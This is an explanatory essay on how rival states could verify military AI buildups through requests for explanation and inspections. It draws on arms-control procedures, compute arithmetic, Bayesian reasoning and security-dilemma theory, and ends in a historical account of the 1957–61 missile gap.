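# Verifying military AI buildups through requests for explanation and inspection between rival states

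## What is a transparency demand, and what must it establish about military AI?

A transparency demand is a request by one state that another explain a military activity or open it to inspection. States have made such demands for decades over troop movements, missiles and chemical plants, mostly under agreements that specified who could ask, how soon the other side had to answer and what inspectors could see. Military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to verify, because much of what a rival would want to check is software and the buildings that house it look much like commercial ones.

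Suppose one state's satellites photograph a large new computing site in a rival's interior. The site has its own electrical substation, a cooling plant and a double fence, and the company that will run it also sells targeting software to the rival's army. The site could train military models, serve a commercial chatbot, or do both at different times. The observing government can keep watching, ask what the site is for, demand to send inspectors, or assume the worst and build a site of its own, which the rival will then photograph. Theorists call this trap the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond.

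Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state's declaration or commitment is true. Specialists often use the word more narrowly. A panel of government experts, in a report published by the United Nations (2007), described it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations, which could come from treaties, looser arrangements or Security Council decisions. Gleason (2024), writing on arms control in space, treats "verification of compliance" as a term of art that implies a legally binding treaty. A rival that has promised nothing about AI cannot be in breach of anything, so an inspector would have no standard to hold the computing site to. A request for explanation, which is a transparency demand for a statement without access to sites, can supply one. Once the rival's foreign ministry has declared that the site runs weather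 forecasts, further evidence can support or contradict that claim.

Many transparency demands are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps, such as notification or a hotline, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. *Military CBMs*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes them as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce tension and build trust. In the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre adopt a division of these measures into information-sharing, inspection and observation, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. In arms control, by contrast, states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate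 Military AI Risks*, make the same distinction and suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, which leaves confidence-building as the more readily available tool. The disarmament advisory board whose report the United Nations (2026) issued in August considered AI among other technologies and counted transparency and confidence-building measures among the "indispensable pillars" of peace and security.

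### From watching to a challenge inspection

The least demanding option is to watch a rival through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, used without the other side's help. Krass's *Verification* (1985), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traced the phrase to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and remarked that states unable to afford such systems found the arrangement highly unsatisfactory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia collected most of their compliance information this way and confirmed it through the data exchanges and on-site inspections that treaties have required since the 1980s. It also describes the American test, under which a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States can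 be confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if it would not catch every violation. Applying this test to AI would require someone to specify how much computing is militarily significant and how quickly it becomes so.

Even watching a rival works better with its agreement. In the American-Soviet Interim Agreement of 1972, whose text the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them, though neither had to change its current construction practices. A government watching a rival's data centre has no such promise unless the rival has made one, and an ordinary roof hides the chips whether or not anyone meant to conceal them. The government can learn that the site exists, how big it is and how fast it is growing, and it may get some idea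 of the power supply. It mostly cannot learn what programs run inside, though an intercepted message or a human source might reveal something about them.

A request for explanation adds the other side's own account. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has the best-developed procedure, set out in a handbook (OSCE, 2011). A participating state may ask another to explain unusual and unscheduled activities of its armed forces, if they are militarily significant and take place outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. The other state must answer within 48 hours, and every participating state receives both the request and the reply. If the asking state is still concerned, it can call for a meeting, which should convene within a further 48 hours, and either side can then bring in the full membership. Separately, a state may invite concerned neighbours to visit, on terms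 that the host sets. These procedures give the asking state a statement on the record, made in front of third parties, that it can compare with its own pictures. The current OSCE rule would not help much with the computing site, though, because it applies to armed forces operating away from their usual bases, and a data centre does not move.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article sets out a longer sequence of steps in a single text. A state that doubts another's compliance may ask for clarification, and the other must reply within 10 days with enough information to settle the doubt and explain how the information settles it. The asking state can also send its request through the Executive Council, the treaty's standing body of member states. If the reply is inadequate, the asking state can request further clarification, and the Council may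 have a group of experts examine the available data. A doubt still unresolved after 60 days can go to a special session of all the parties.

Inspection provides a different kind of evidence because outsiders see the site for themselves. In an agreed inspection, the two sides decide beforehand which sites inspectors may enter and what they may measure there. The visit can confirm or refute a declaration about those sites, but it provides no evidence about a site the inspected state left off the list. A challenge inspection addresses that gap by letting another party request an inspection of a suspected site on short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may name any location in another member's territory, and the inspected state may learn of the request as little as 12 hours before the team reaches its border. The request must include the information that gave rise to the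 concern. The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection it finds frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only by a three-quarter majority within 12 hours of receiving the request, and neither of the two states concerned has a vote. The inspected state may shield sensitive installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons, which is known as managed access. The inspectors' final report describes what they found and how much access and cooperation they received.

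States do not have to take these steps in order. The convention urges them to seek clarification first whenever possible, but they keep the right to go straight to a challenge inspection. SIPRI also distinguished monitoring techniques, which it arranged from national technical means up to unlimited on-site inspection, from the procedures parties use to settle an ambiguity. This distinction is useful here because a government might have excellent images but no agreed forum for raising them.

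According to the 2007 United Nations panel, how much a challenge inspection can find depends on whether states are willing to use the procedure and can identify the right location in time. Inspectors must also arrive before the evidence is gone and get sufficient access, including to documents and staff. The panel still judged the instrument potentially useful because it raises both the risk of detection and the cost of hiding. At an AI facility, inspectors would find the machines more reliably than any trace of what they had been doing. Nobody could plausibly clear 100,000 chips out of a building in 12 hours, but an operator could stop a job, delete its logs and move a trained model elsewhere well within that time.

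### What a rival has, what it can do and what it intends

A government that asks about the computing site probably wants to know several things, some of which are easier to verify by inspection than others. The easiest is how many chips the other state has, because inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and compare the total with the state's declaration, much as earlier inspectors counted missiles.

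A transparency demand can partly establish capability, meaning what the other side could do with its holdings. Capability is hard to judge because the same chip can run a logistics program or guide a swarm of drones. CNAS observed that as military capabilities move into software, policymakers may find it harder to judge relative strength, which raises the risk of miscalculation. It also allowed that AI applied to intelligence work could instead make military power easier to see. Older inspections could rely on physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, and as Fujimoto and Benz recount, the two looked identical from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement for AI. Methods for reading a network's internal workings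 are not yet mature enough for experts on both sides to accept the result as conclusive. An inspector with access to a model could test it, but the test would show only how the model behaved on the tasks chosen. Whether the rival's army could use the model well in a war also depends on training, doctrine and the weapons it connects to.

Inspections cannot observe intention. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a challenge inspection to the "sole purpose of determining facts" relating to possible non-compliance. This restriction is sensible because no sample or document shows what a leadership will decide in three years. Documents might record present plans, but plans change. Governments have to infer intention from a rival's conduct, including how it responds to their questions.

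### The parts of a military AI buildup, and why proposals start from compute

A military AI buildup consists of chips and the data centres that hold them, trained models and their training data, the weapons and command systems that use the models, and the people who know how to build and operate all this. Drones and missiles are the most visible part, but command systems may matter more. Fujimoto and Benz describe the American programme for joint command and control, which divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second stage, where it sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster, and one line of effort links the system to nuclear command. Very little of this would be visible from the air. Private companies also drive much of the technology, and defence contractors adapt their models, so a site may contribute to a buildup without belonging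 to any army.

Proposals for verification tend to start from compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is mostly because advanced chips are easier to detect than models, data or skills. Chips are manufactured objects that draw electricity, give off heat and, for the largest projects, have to work together in great numbers, while a model can be copied onto a drive, data leave few outward marks, and an engineer's skills can't be seen in a photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months. Within that scope, it distinguishes checking that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims from checking that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Counting compute narrows down where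 large models could have come from, but an inspector still has to identify the models, data and code.

The amount of computing a site can do over a period is a simple product:

total compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical maximum that it actually achieves; chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the rate of one Nvidia H100 in the arithmetic commonly used for training. (Analysts therefore often state a site's size in H100-equivalents, one unit being the computing capacity of a single H100.) At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the site performs

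100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Errors also multiply, so if an outside observer knows only that the building holds 50,000 to 100,000 chips running at 20% to 40% of their maximum, the estimate ranges from about 0.8 × 10^26 to 3.1 × 10^26, a factor of four. Doubt about the type of chip or the length of the run would widen the range. A declaration would narrow it, and access to power records would narrow it more.

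Even an exact total does not show what military AI a state has built. The same 3.1 × 10^26 operations might go into one very large model, a thousand small ones, or answers to customers' queries. The small model that steers a drone may need so little compute that it would not show up in such a count. Compute is therefore a good starting point for verifying the largest systems but a poor guide to the rest of an arsenal. Baker and colleagues concede that proving a developer kept training below some number of operations does not prove that the number addressed the danger, which takes a separate analysis.

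### How evidence should change a belief

Since no single observation will settle what the site is for, a government needs a way to weigh partial evidence. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives one. Stated in odds, it runs:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance that the site is mainly military at one in four (odds of 1 to 3). New images then show soldiers at the gate. If nine in ten military sites have such guards and three in ten commercial ones do, the guards are three times as likely at a military site. This triples the odds to even, so the analysts should raise their estimate to one half. A second substation should barely change the estimate, because either kind of site needs the power. If two agencies report the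 same photograph, the analysts should count the soldiers only once.

The rule also explains why intentions are hard to verify by inspection. A security seeker arms only to protect what it has, while an expansionist state would use force to gain more even if it were secure. If both would build the same data centre, the ratio is close to one, and even a sharp photograph of it barely changes the odds that the state is one type rather than the other.

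## Why can a defensive military buildup look like preparation for attack?

A state that arms only to protect itself often buys the same weapons as a state that plans a conquest. Before the First World War, Britain depended on sea trade and kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes. The same navy could blockade Germany and take its colonies, whatever the British government intended. When Germany started building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, judged the British position half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade was to the British fleet.

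The political scientist John Herz had named this predicament the security dilemma a generation earlier. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) argued that groups living side by side with no higher authority over them can never feel entirely safe from one another, so each keeps gathering power. He found this pattern in most periods of history, long before the atomic bomb. It can start even when no group wants conquest.

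At about the same time, the English historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar trap as a failure of imagination. Each side feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the other's, and because it knows it means no harm, it sees no reason for the other side to be nervous. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), republished in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, Butterfield argued that two powers could both want peace and still end up at war. Herz traced the problem to the absence of any authority above states, which a rival's explanation cannot supply. Butterfield put more weight on ignorance of the other side's fears, which a believable explanation might reduce.

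### Why states that want restraint still arm

Jervis explained the problem with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Each would rather share the stag. However, a hunter who suspects that another will run does better to chase a rabbit himself, because he gets nothing if he is left at his post. Two states in this position would each most prefer mutual restraint, followed by arming alone, then an arms race, and finally restraint while the rival arms.

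Give these outcomes the invented values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let p be the probability that the rival will hold back. Then:

value of restraint = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of arming = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is worth more to a state than arming only if the probability that its rival also shows restraint is above one half. Even a state that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will therefore arm if it thinks the rival is slightly more likely to arm than to hold back.

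The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to be caught unarmed, and Jervis thought this fear drives the dilemma more than anything else. If being caught unarmed is worth 1.8 instead of 1, restraint becomes the better choice once p passes one sixth. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough behind the Channel to wait until an aggressor had made his intentions clear, but Austria could not wait that long because it had strong powers all around it.

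Inspection can help by making each side more confident that the other will cooperate. Jervis argued that when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers, though even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful. He saw a similar benefit in splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, since each side can then check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats.

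If the top two preferences are swapped, so that each state would rather be armed alone than see both sides hold back, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the rival holds back with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p for restraint and 2 + 2p for arming, so arming is better by 1 whatever the value of p. If the game is played only once, proof that a rival's new computing site is harmless would not stop such a state from building a military one. Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later.

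### The spiral model and the deterrence model

History offers contradictory lessons about how a government should respond when a rival arms. Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasts two models of how the response can go wrong. In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. One arms or makes threats, expecting the other to back down, but the other takes this as proof of hostility and arms too. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand, and its opponents make concessions, hoping to satisfy it. The expansionist state concludes that they lack resolve and keeps demanding more until they fight. In both models, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a government causes a war by adopting a policy that it wrongly expects to bring compliance.

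A government cannot pick a sensible policy from a rival's buildup alone. It also needs a view of why the rival is arming. Concessions may calm a frightened state, whereas threats give it one more reason to arm. If the rival is expansionist, threats may restrain it, but concessions encourage it.

Britain badly misjudged Germany's intentions in the 1930s. According to Jervis, its leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly in reaction to what they believed had caused the First World War. That approach would have suited a Germany that only wanted security. By January 1939 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had become more sceptical. When Mussolini assured him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain answered that no combination of powers could any longer attack Germany successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

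At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan have 70% as many heavy cruisers as the American navy and insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said that his country would take this as a sign that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. Jervis cautioned that such readings are often wrong, because states underestimate how much they threaten others. Leaders assume that the rival knows their arms are defensive, and then treat the rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, implied to a Senate committee that any Soviet objection to NATO would be a sign of guilt. He said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

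Some spirals do not depend on such mistakes. Another set of notes on MIT OpenCourseWare uses "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and uses "tragic" for those that stem from security competition itself. An honest explanation of a buildup could correct a misperception, but it would help less if the two governments already understood each other well and were still afraid to fall behind.

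### What a buildup reveals depends on the weapons

In the 1978 article, Jervis argued that one state's gain in security does not always have to come at another's expense. Whether it does depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones (offence-defence differentiation).

Attack has a cost advantage if offsetting each dollar spent on it takes more than a dollar of defence. When defence is cheaper, each side can answer the other's latest buildup with a smaller one, so the race dies down. Attack has a timing advantage if striking first helps, and a crisis can then turn into a war that neither side planned. Leaders' beliefs about these advantages can matter as much as the facts. In 1914, most European governments expected a short war in which the first to move would win. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence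 an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that the armies would have run for their own trenches had they known this.

Telling offensive forces from defensive ones is hard. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who spent years in disarmament talks between the world wars, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. The British foreign secretary John Simon replied that even if the line is blurred, many cases fall clearly on one side or the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis largely agreed with Simon. Fixed guns and forts can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy his territory, while heavy mobile artillery is especially useful for breaking through fortifications, and weapons that rely on surprise are almost always offensive. But Jervis also gave examples that are difficult to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only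 hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would rethink their foreign policies. Those forts were defensive, but they also made it easier for Germany to threaten its other neighbours.

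Combining the two questions gives the four situations that Jervis called worlds. A buildup reveals something different in each:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones | Arming reveals almost nothing about motive, because security seekers also need to be ready to strike first. | The type of weapon reveals little. An unusually large quantity is some evidence of expansionist aims, though a very anxious state might also buy it. |
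| Observers can tell them apart | Buying offensive forces gives warning of a possible attack, but a frightened state may also buy them if defence is too expensive. | Buying offensive forces is strong evidence of expansionist aims. Defensive purchases need not alarm anyone. |

Before 1914, Europe's leaders saw themselves in a situation close to one where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike. Jervis thought that for most of history the forces have looked alike but defence has been stronger. He suggested that if the leaders had understood the technology they already had, Europe could have enjoyed the safest combination in the decade before the war, with defence stronger and the two kinds of force distinguishable.

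States can make a defensive buildup look less threatening by choosing different weapons. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy cities in retaliation or hit the other side's missiles first, so an observer learns little about a state's intentions from seeing it build more of them. Submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not much use for finding other submarines, so each side could build them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A state that wanted to destroy that ability would have needed anti-submarine forces, and buying those revealed more about its intentions. Even this sign was imperfect, because navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping.

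### How far arming should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much these differences matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is expansionist, and the rival then arms. If offensive and defensive forces look alike, an expansionist state might arm 90% of the time and a frightened security seeker 70%. The updated probability that the rival is expansionist is:

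(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%

The government has learned very little. Suppose instead that the rival has bought weapons of a kind that security seekers would buy only 20% of the time. The calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82%

Expansionist states behave the same way in both examples. Arming raises the estimated probability that the rival is expansionist more in the second example because security seekers now have an alternative and usually take it. If the rival does not arm, the estimate falls to 25% in the first example and to about 11% in the second.

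A government that makes Acheson's mistake and cannot imagine anyone fearing it might assume that a security seeker would arm only 20% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. On seeing its rival arm, it would become 82% sure that the rival is expansionist, when it should be only 56% sure. Its own buildup makes the error worse, because each new weapon it buys gives a frightened rival more reason to arm.

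Repeated purchases need similar care because they are rarely independent evidence. If they were, five rounds of arming, each with the 90% and 70% figures, would raise the estimate from 50% to about 78%. But a state that was frightened enough to arm last year will probably arm again this year, especially if its rival has armed in the meantime. Leaders seldom calculate like this, and studies find that they judge rivals by other cues, but the calculation shows that they would need to know how often a state that only wanted security would do the same thing.

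A government that correctly judges a rival's buildup must still decide how to respond. In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler separate a dilemma of interpretation (judging what a rival's arms and intentions mean) from a dilemma of response (choosing how to react). When two states respond in ways that leave both less safe, Booth and Wheeler call the result a security paradox. They use "security dilemma" for the difficult choice that comes before it, which a government might still get right.

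Costs link the estimate to the response. Let A be the cost of conciliating an expansionist state and B the cost of confronting a security seeker. If p is now the probability that the rival is expansionist, confrontation is the better choice when:

p > B ÷ (A + B)

If confronting a frightened rival would be as harmful as conciliating an aggressive one, a government should confront its rival when the probability of aggression is above 50%, so it should confront at either 56% or 82%. If confronting a frightened rival would be twice as harmful, perhaps because both sides have nuclear weapons, the threshold rises to 67%, and the government should conciliate at 56% and confront at 82%. Two ministers who agree about the rival may therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

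### How can a security seeker show that it is one?

A state that seeks only security has reason to choose a less ambiguous buildup if an ambiguous one would make its rival nervous. Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that states which rely only on themselves for protection may still do best by cooperating. They can sign arms control agreements, shift spending from offensive to defensive forces, or hold back on their own. These choices can reassure a rival because an expansionist state would give up more by making them. But a state without offensive forces may be unable to retake lost territory or help an ally. As Scharre (2021) summarises Glaser's view in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, arming is sometimes rational even if competitors will arm in response, while in other situations a state does better with restraint or arms control.

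In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd modelled when such gestures should convince a rival. He treated reassurance as a costly signal, meaning an act that a trustworthy state is willing to take and an untrustworthy one would rather avoid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security seeker would lose 3 by scrapping its longest-range missiles, because it never planned to use them for conquest, while an expansionist state would lose 10. If either would gain 6 from being trusted, scrapping the missiles would leave the security seeker 3 ahead and the expansionist state 4 behind. Only the security seeker would scrap them, so its rival can believe the gesture. If the two states would lose only 1 and 2, both would scrap their missiles and the rival would learn nothing.

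Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union accepted deep missile cuts with inspections, withdrew from Afghanistan and announced that it would cut its forces by half a million troops. Western governments had heard peaceful declarations from Moscow for decades, but Kydd argued that these steps changed minds because they gave up real military power. A statement that a new computing site will forecast the weather gives up no military power, so on its own it should reassure a rival very little.

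### Greed, and the limits of knowing intentions

The most common objection to the security dilemma is that it treats every state as innocent. A reviewer in The Spectator raised it against Butterfield in 1951, arguing that he carried Christian charity almost to excess and that the power of bad men is never negligible. Randall Schweller developed the point in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). If all states wanted only security and knew this about each other, none would have anything to fear. The theory therefore depends on at least the possibility that some state is aggressive. Schweller argues that many conflicts happen because a state really does want what others have, in which case trying to reassure it is useless or even harmful.

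Defenders of the theory can accept most of this. A security dilemma requires only that a government cannot rule out that its rival is expansionist, and a harmless rival may have no quick way to prove its intentions. Greed and fear can also coexist, since a state that would like more territory may still worry about losing what it has. Schweller's objection matters more for diagnosing a hostile relationship, because it is a mistake to assume that the hostility must rest on a misunderstanding. Britain made roughly that mistake about Hitler. Historians still disagree about how many wars greed explains, and even about its role in 1914.

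John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers can never be certain of one another's intentions, and that even a peaceful government may give way to an aggressive one, so a prudent state gathers as much power as it can. Sebastian Rosato, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), examined the evidence that more optimistic scholars use to judge a rival's intentions, including its domestic institutions, arms policy and past behaviour. He concluded that none of it is reliable enough, because states with quite different intentions can look and act alike.

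Most decisions don't require certainty, however. By the threshold above, Mearsheimer's advice makes sense if trusting the wrong rival would be catastrophic. If that mistake were 19 times as harmful as confronting a security seeker, a government should confront its rival whenever the chance of expansionist aims exceeds 5%. To lower its estimate from 50% to 5%, the government would need evidence that is 19 times as likely from a security seeker as from an expansionist state. The restraint in the second worked example was only eight times as likely, so one such act would not be enough, but two independent ones would.

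Their point about the future is harder to answer. Jervis conceded that leaders cannot bind their successors, but replied that a new government with aggressive plans would usually need time to build offensive weapons, and other states would notice the buildup. AI may weaken that reply, because an army can load new software onto the drones it already has much faster than it can build a fleet.

### Is US-China military AI competition a security dilemma?

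Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks that the AI competition between the United States and China has many features of a security dilemma. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) takes four elements from Herz: no authority above states, mutual suspicion, competitive security measures and a loss of security for everyone. No binding global treaty governs AI. Washington saw Chinese industrial plans such as "Made in China 2025" as a challenge to its leadership, and Beijing sees American export controls as an attempt to contain it. The evidence for a general loss of security is thinner. Xiao cites surveys that found widespread insecurity across many countries, but wars and trade disputes could produce this without AI.

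Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that because AI systems are opaque and change quickly, intentions are difficult to verify and fear of strategic miscalculation grows. Xiao also writes that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats trust as a condition for cooperation. Chinese officials could therefore think that an American request for explanation should come only after trust has been established.

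Qi Haotian, of Peking University, doubts that fear is the whole explanation. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi agrees that China and the United States both worry about falling behind and that one side's deployments push the other to spend more. But Qi argues that both also hope to use the technology to change the balance in their favour, not just to preserve what they have, which Qi thinks could be worse than an ordinary security dilemma.

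A state can seek military superiority because it wants to dominate or because it believes that anything less would leave it exposed, and its procurement might look identical in either case. The rivalry resembles a Stag Hunt if each government would give up a lead once it was sure that the other would do the same. Qi expects neither to make concessions on military advantage, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but sees a shared interest in avoiding accidents and loss of control. If Qi is right, transparency could help both sides check whether a dangerous incident was real even while they compete for superior weapons.

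"Arms race" is a narrower claim than "security dilemma", and Scharre argued in 2021 that it did not apply to military AI. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5%. Bloomberg Government estimated that American defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Although this is a share of the budget and not a growth rate, it supports his conclusion for that period, because even doubling AI spending would have raised total spending by less than 1%. The estimate does not cover later years. Scharre also noted that AI's military cost is hard to isolate because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

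Scharre thought that "security dilemma" was the better description, mainly because of speed. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its opponent may feel compelled to do the same, even if the automated decisions are poor. Both could end up with less control over a war and no lasting advantage. He also worried that militaries might cut testing short for fear of being late. Neither danger requires a large budget, and a government could create both while believing that it was only keeping up.

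The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether AI favours attack. Qi sees the greatest danger in better reconnaissance, which might let the stronger side find and strike its rival's nuclear retaliatory forces. A weaker state that feared this could feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. AI would then play much the same role as anti-submarine forces did in the 1970s. However, Qi is reasoning about what the technology might make possible and offers no test showing that any military can use AI this way.

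Other uses help the defender. Scharre mentions automated systems that protect ships, bases and vehicles from incoming rockets and missiles, where people would react too slowly. Yet the Egyptian air defences of 1973 also protected an attacking army, and better automated defences could do the same. Whether AI favours attack probably varies by task, so judging the technology as a whole would not help an observer much. A government would learn more about a rival's aims from which sensors and weapons the software controls and where the rival deploys them.

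## How do governments read a rival's buildup in practice?

Governments look at more than weapons when they judge a rival's intentions, and different parts of the same government look at different things. *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014) compares how political leaders and intelligence services judged a rival's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration as détente with the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Reagan administration near the end of the Cold War. Yarhi-Milo's article *In the Eye of the Beholder* drew on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

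### What leaders notice and what analysts count

*Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, the opening chapter of Yarhi-Milo's book, sets out earlier scholars' proposals for how governments might infer a rival's intentions. They might look at the size and growth of its forces (the capabilities thesis), its plans for using them (the doctrine thesis), or costly actions such as signing a binding treaty or invading a neighbour (the behaviour thesis). Yarhi-Milo's own "selective attention" thesis starts from the fact that no one can follow everything. Leaders give most weight to vivid information, such as a face-to-face meeting or a shocking event, and to signs that fit what they already believe. Intelligence services give most weight to the rival's military inventory, which they have the staff and equipment to track.

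The chapter also places the opportunistic state between the security seeker and the determined expansionist. An opportunistic state would welcome gains but lacks the determination to sacrifice much for them. A firm response might stop it, even if the same response would fail against a determined expansionist.

Chamberlain's view of Hitler shows how much a meeting can influence a leader's judgment of a rival. After their first talks in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but believed Hitler would keep his word. Four months later, he asked Mussolini why Germany needed more arms. Just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter told a television interviewer that it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency. Soviet forces had been growing throughout that time,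 and his intelligence agencies had been reporting it.

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for the selective attention thesis and mixed support for the capabilities and behaviour theses. Her Reagan case complicates Kydd's argument that Gorbachev changed Western minds by giving up real military power. In Moscow in May 1988, at his fourth summit with Gorbachev, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. Gorbachev did not announce his troop cuts until December, but the missile treaty and the first withdrawals from Afghanistan came before the summit, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of the meetings from that of the concessions. Diaries and memoranda help, but they record the reasons people gave, which may differ from what persuaded them.

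Her finding does not mean that analysts judge better than leaders. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler misled him, while Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was largely right. Analysts who focus on weapons can also make large mistakes, especially when they have few weapons to count.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The satellites Sputnik I and Sputnik II followed in the next few weeks. American intelligence agencies responded with a special estimate that the missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) traced the "missile gap" controversy to this estimate. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more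 ICBMs than the United States.

The tests were real, but the United States had very little evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories were making or where the army was putting them. Analysts relied instead on assumptions about what Soviet industry could produce and what Soviet leaders would want. An estimate adopted in February 1960 projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Two months later, a working group under an Army intelligence officer reported that it could identify only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The agencies then re-examined all their evidence on production and deployment for the next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*.

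The Soviet government did not correct the mistake. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961, as president, he asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes.

Better evidence was arriving by then. American U-2 aircraft had photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot one down. From August 1960, Corona satellites photographed much larger areas. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, also began passing documents to the West that described trouble with the ICBM programme. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, his material had no immediate effect on the estimates because it clashed with what analysts expected and they were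 still unsure whether to trust him. The CIA's June estimate (CIA, 1961) still credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers, although the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, Army and Navy recorded separate positions.

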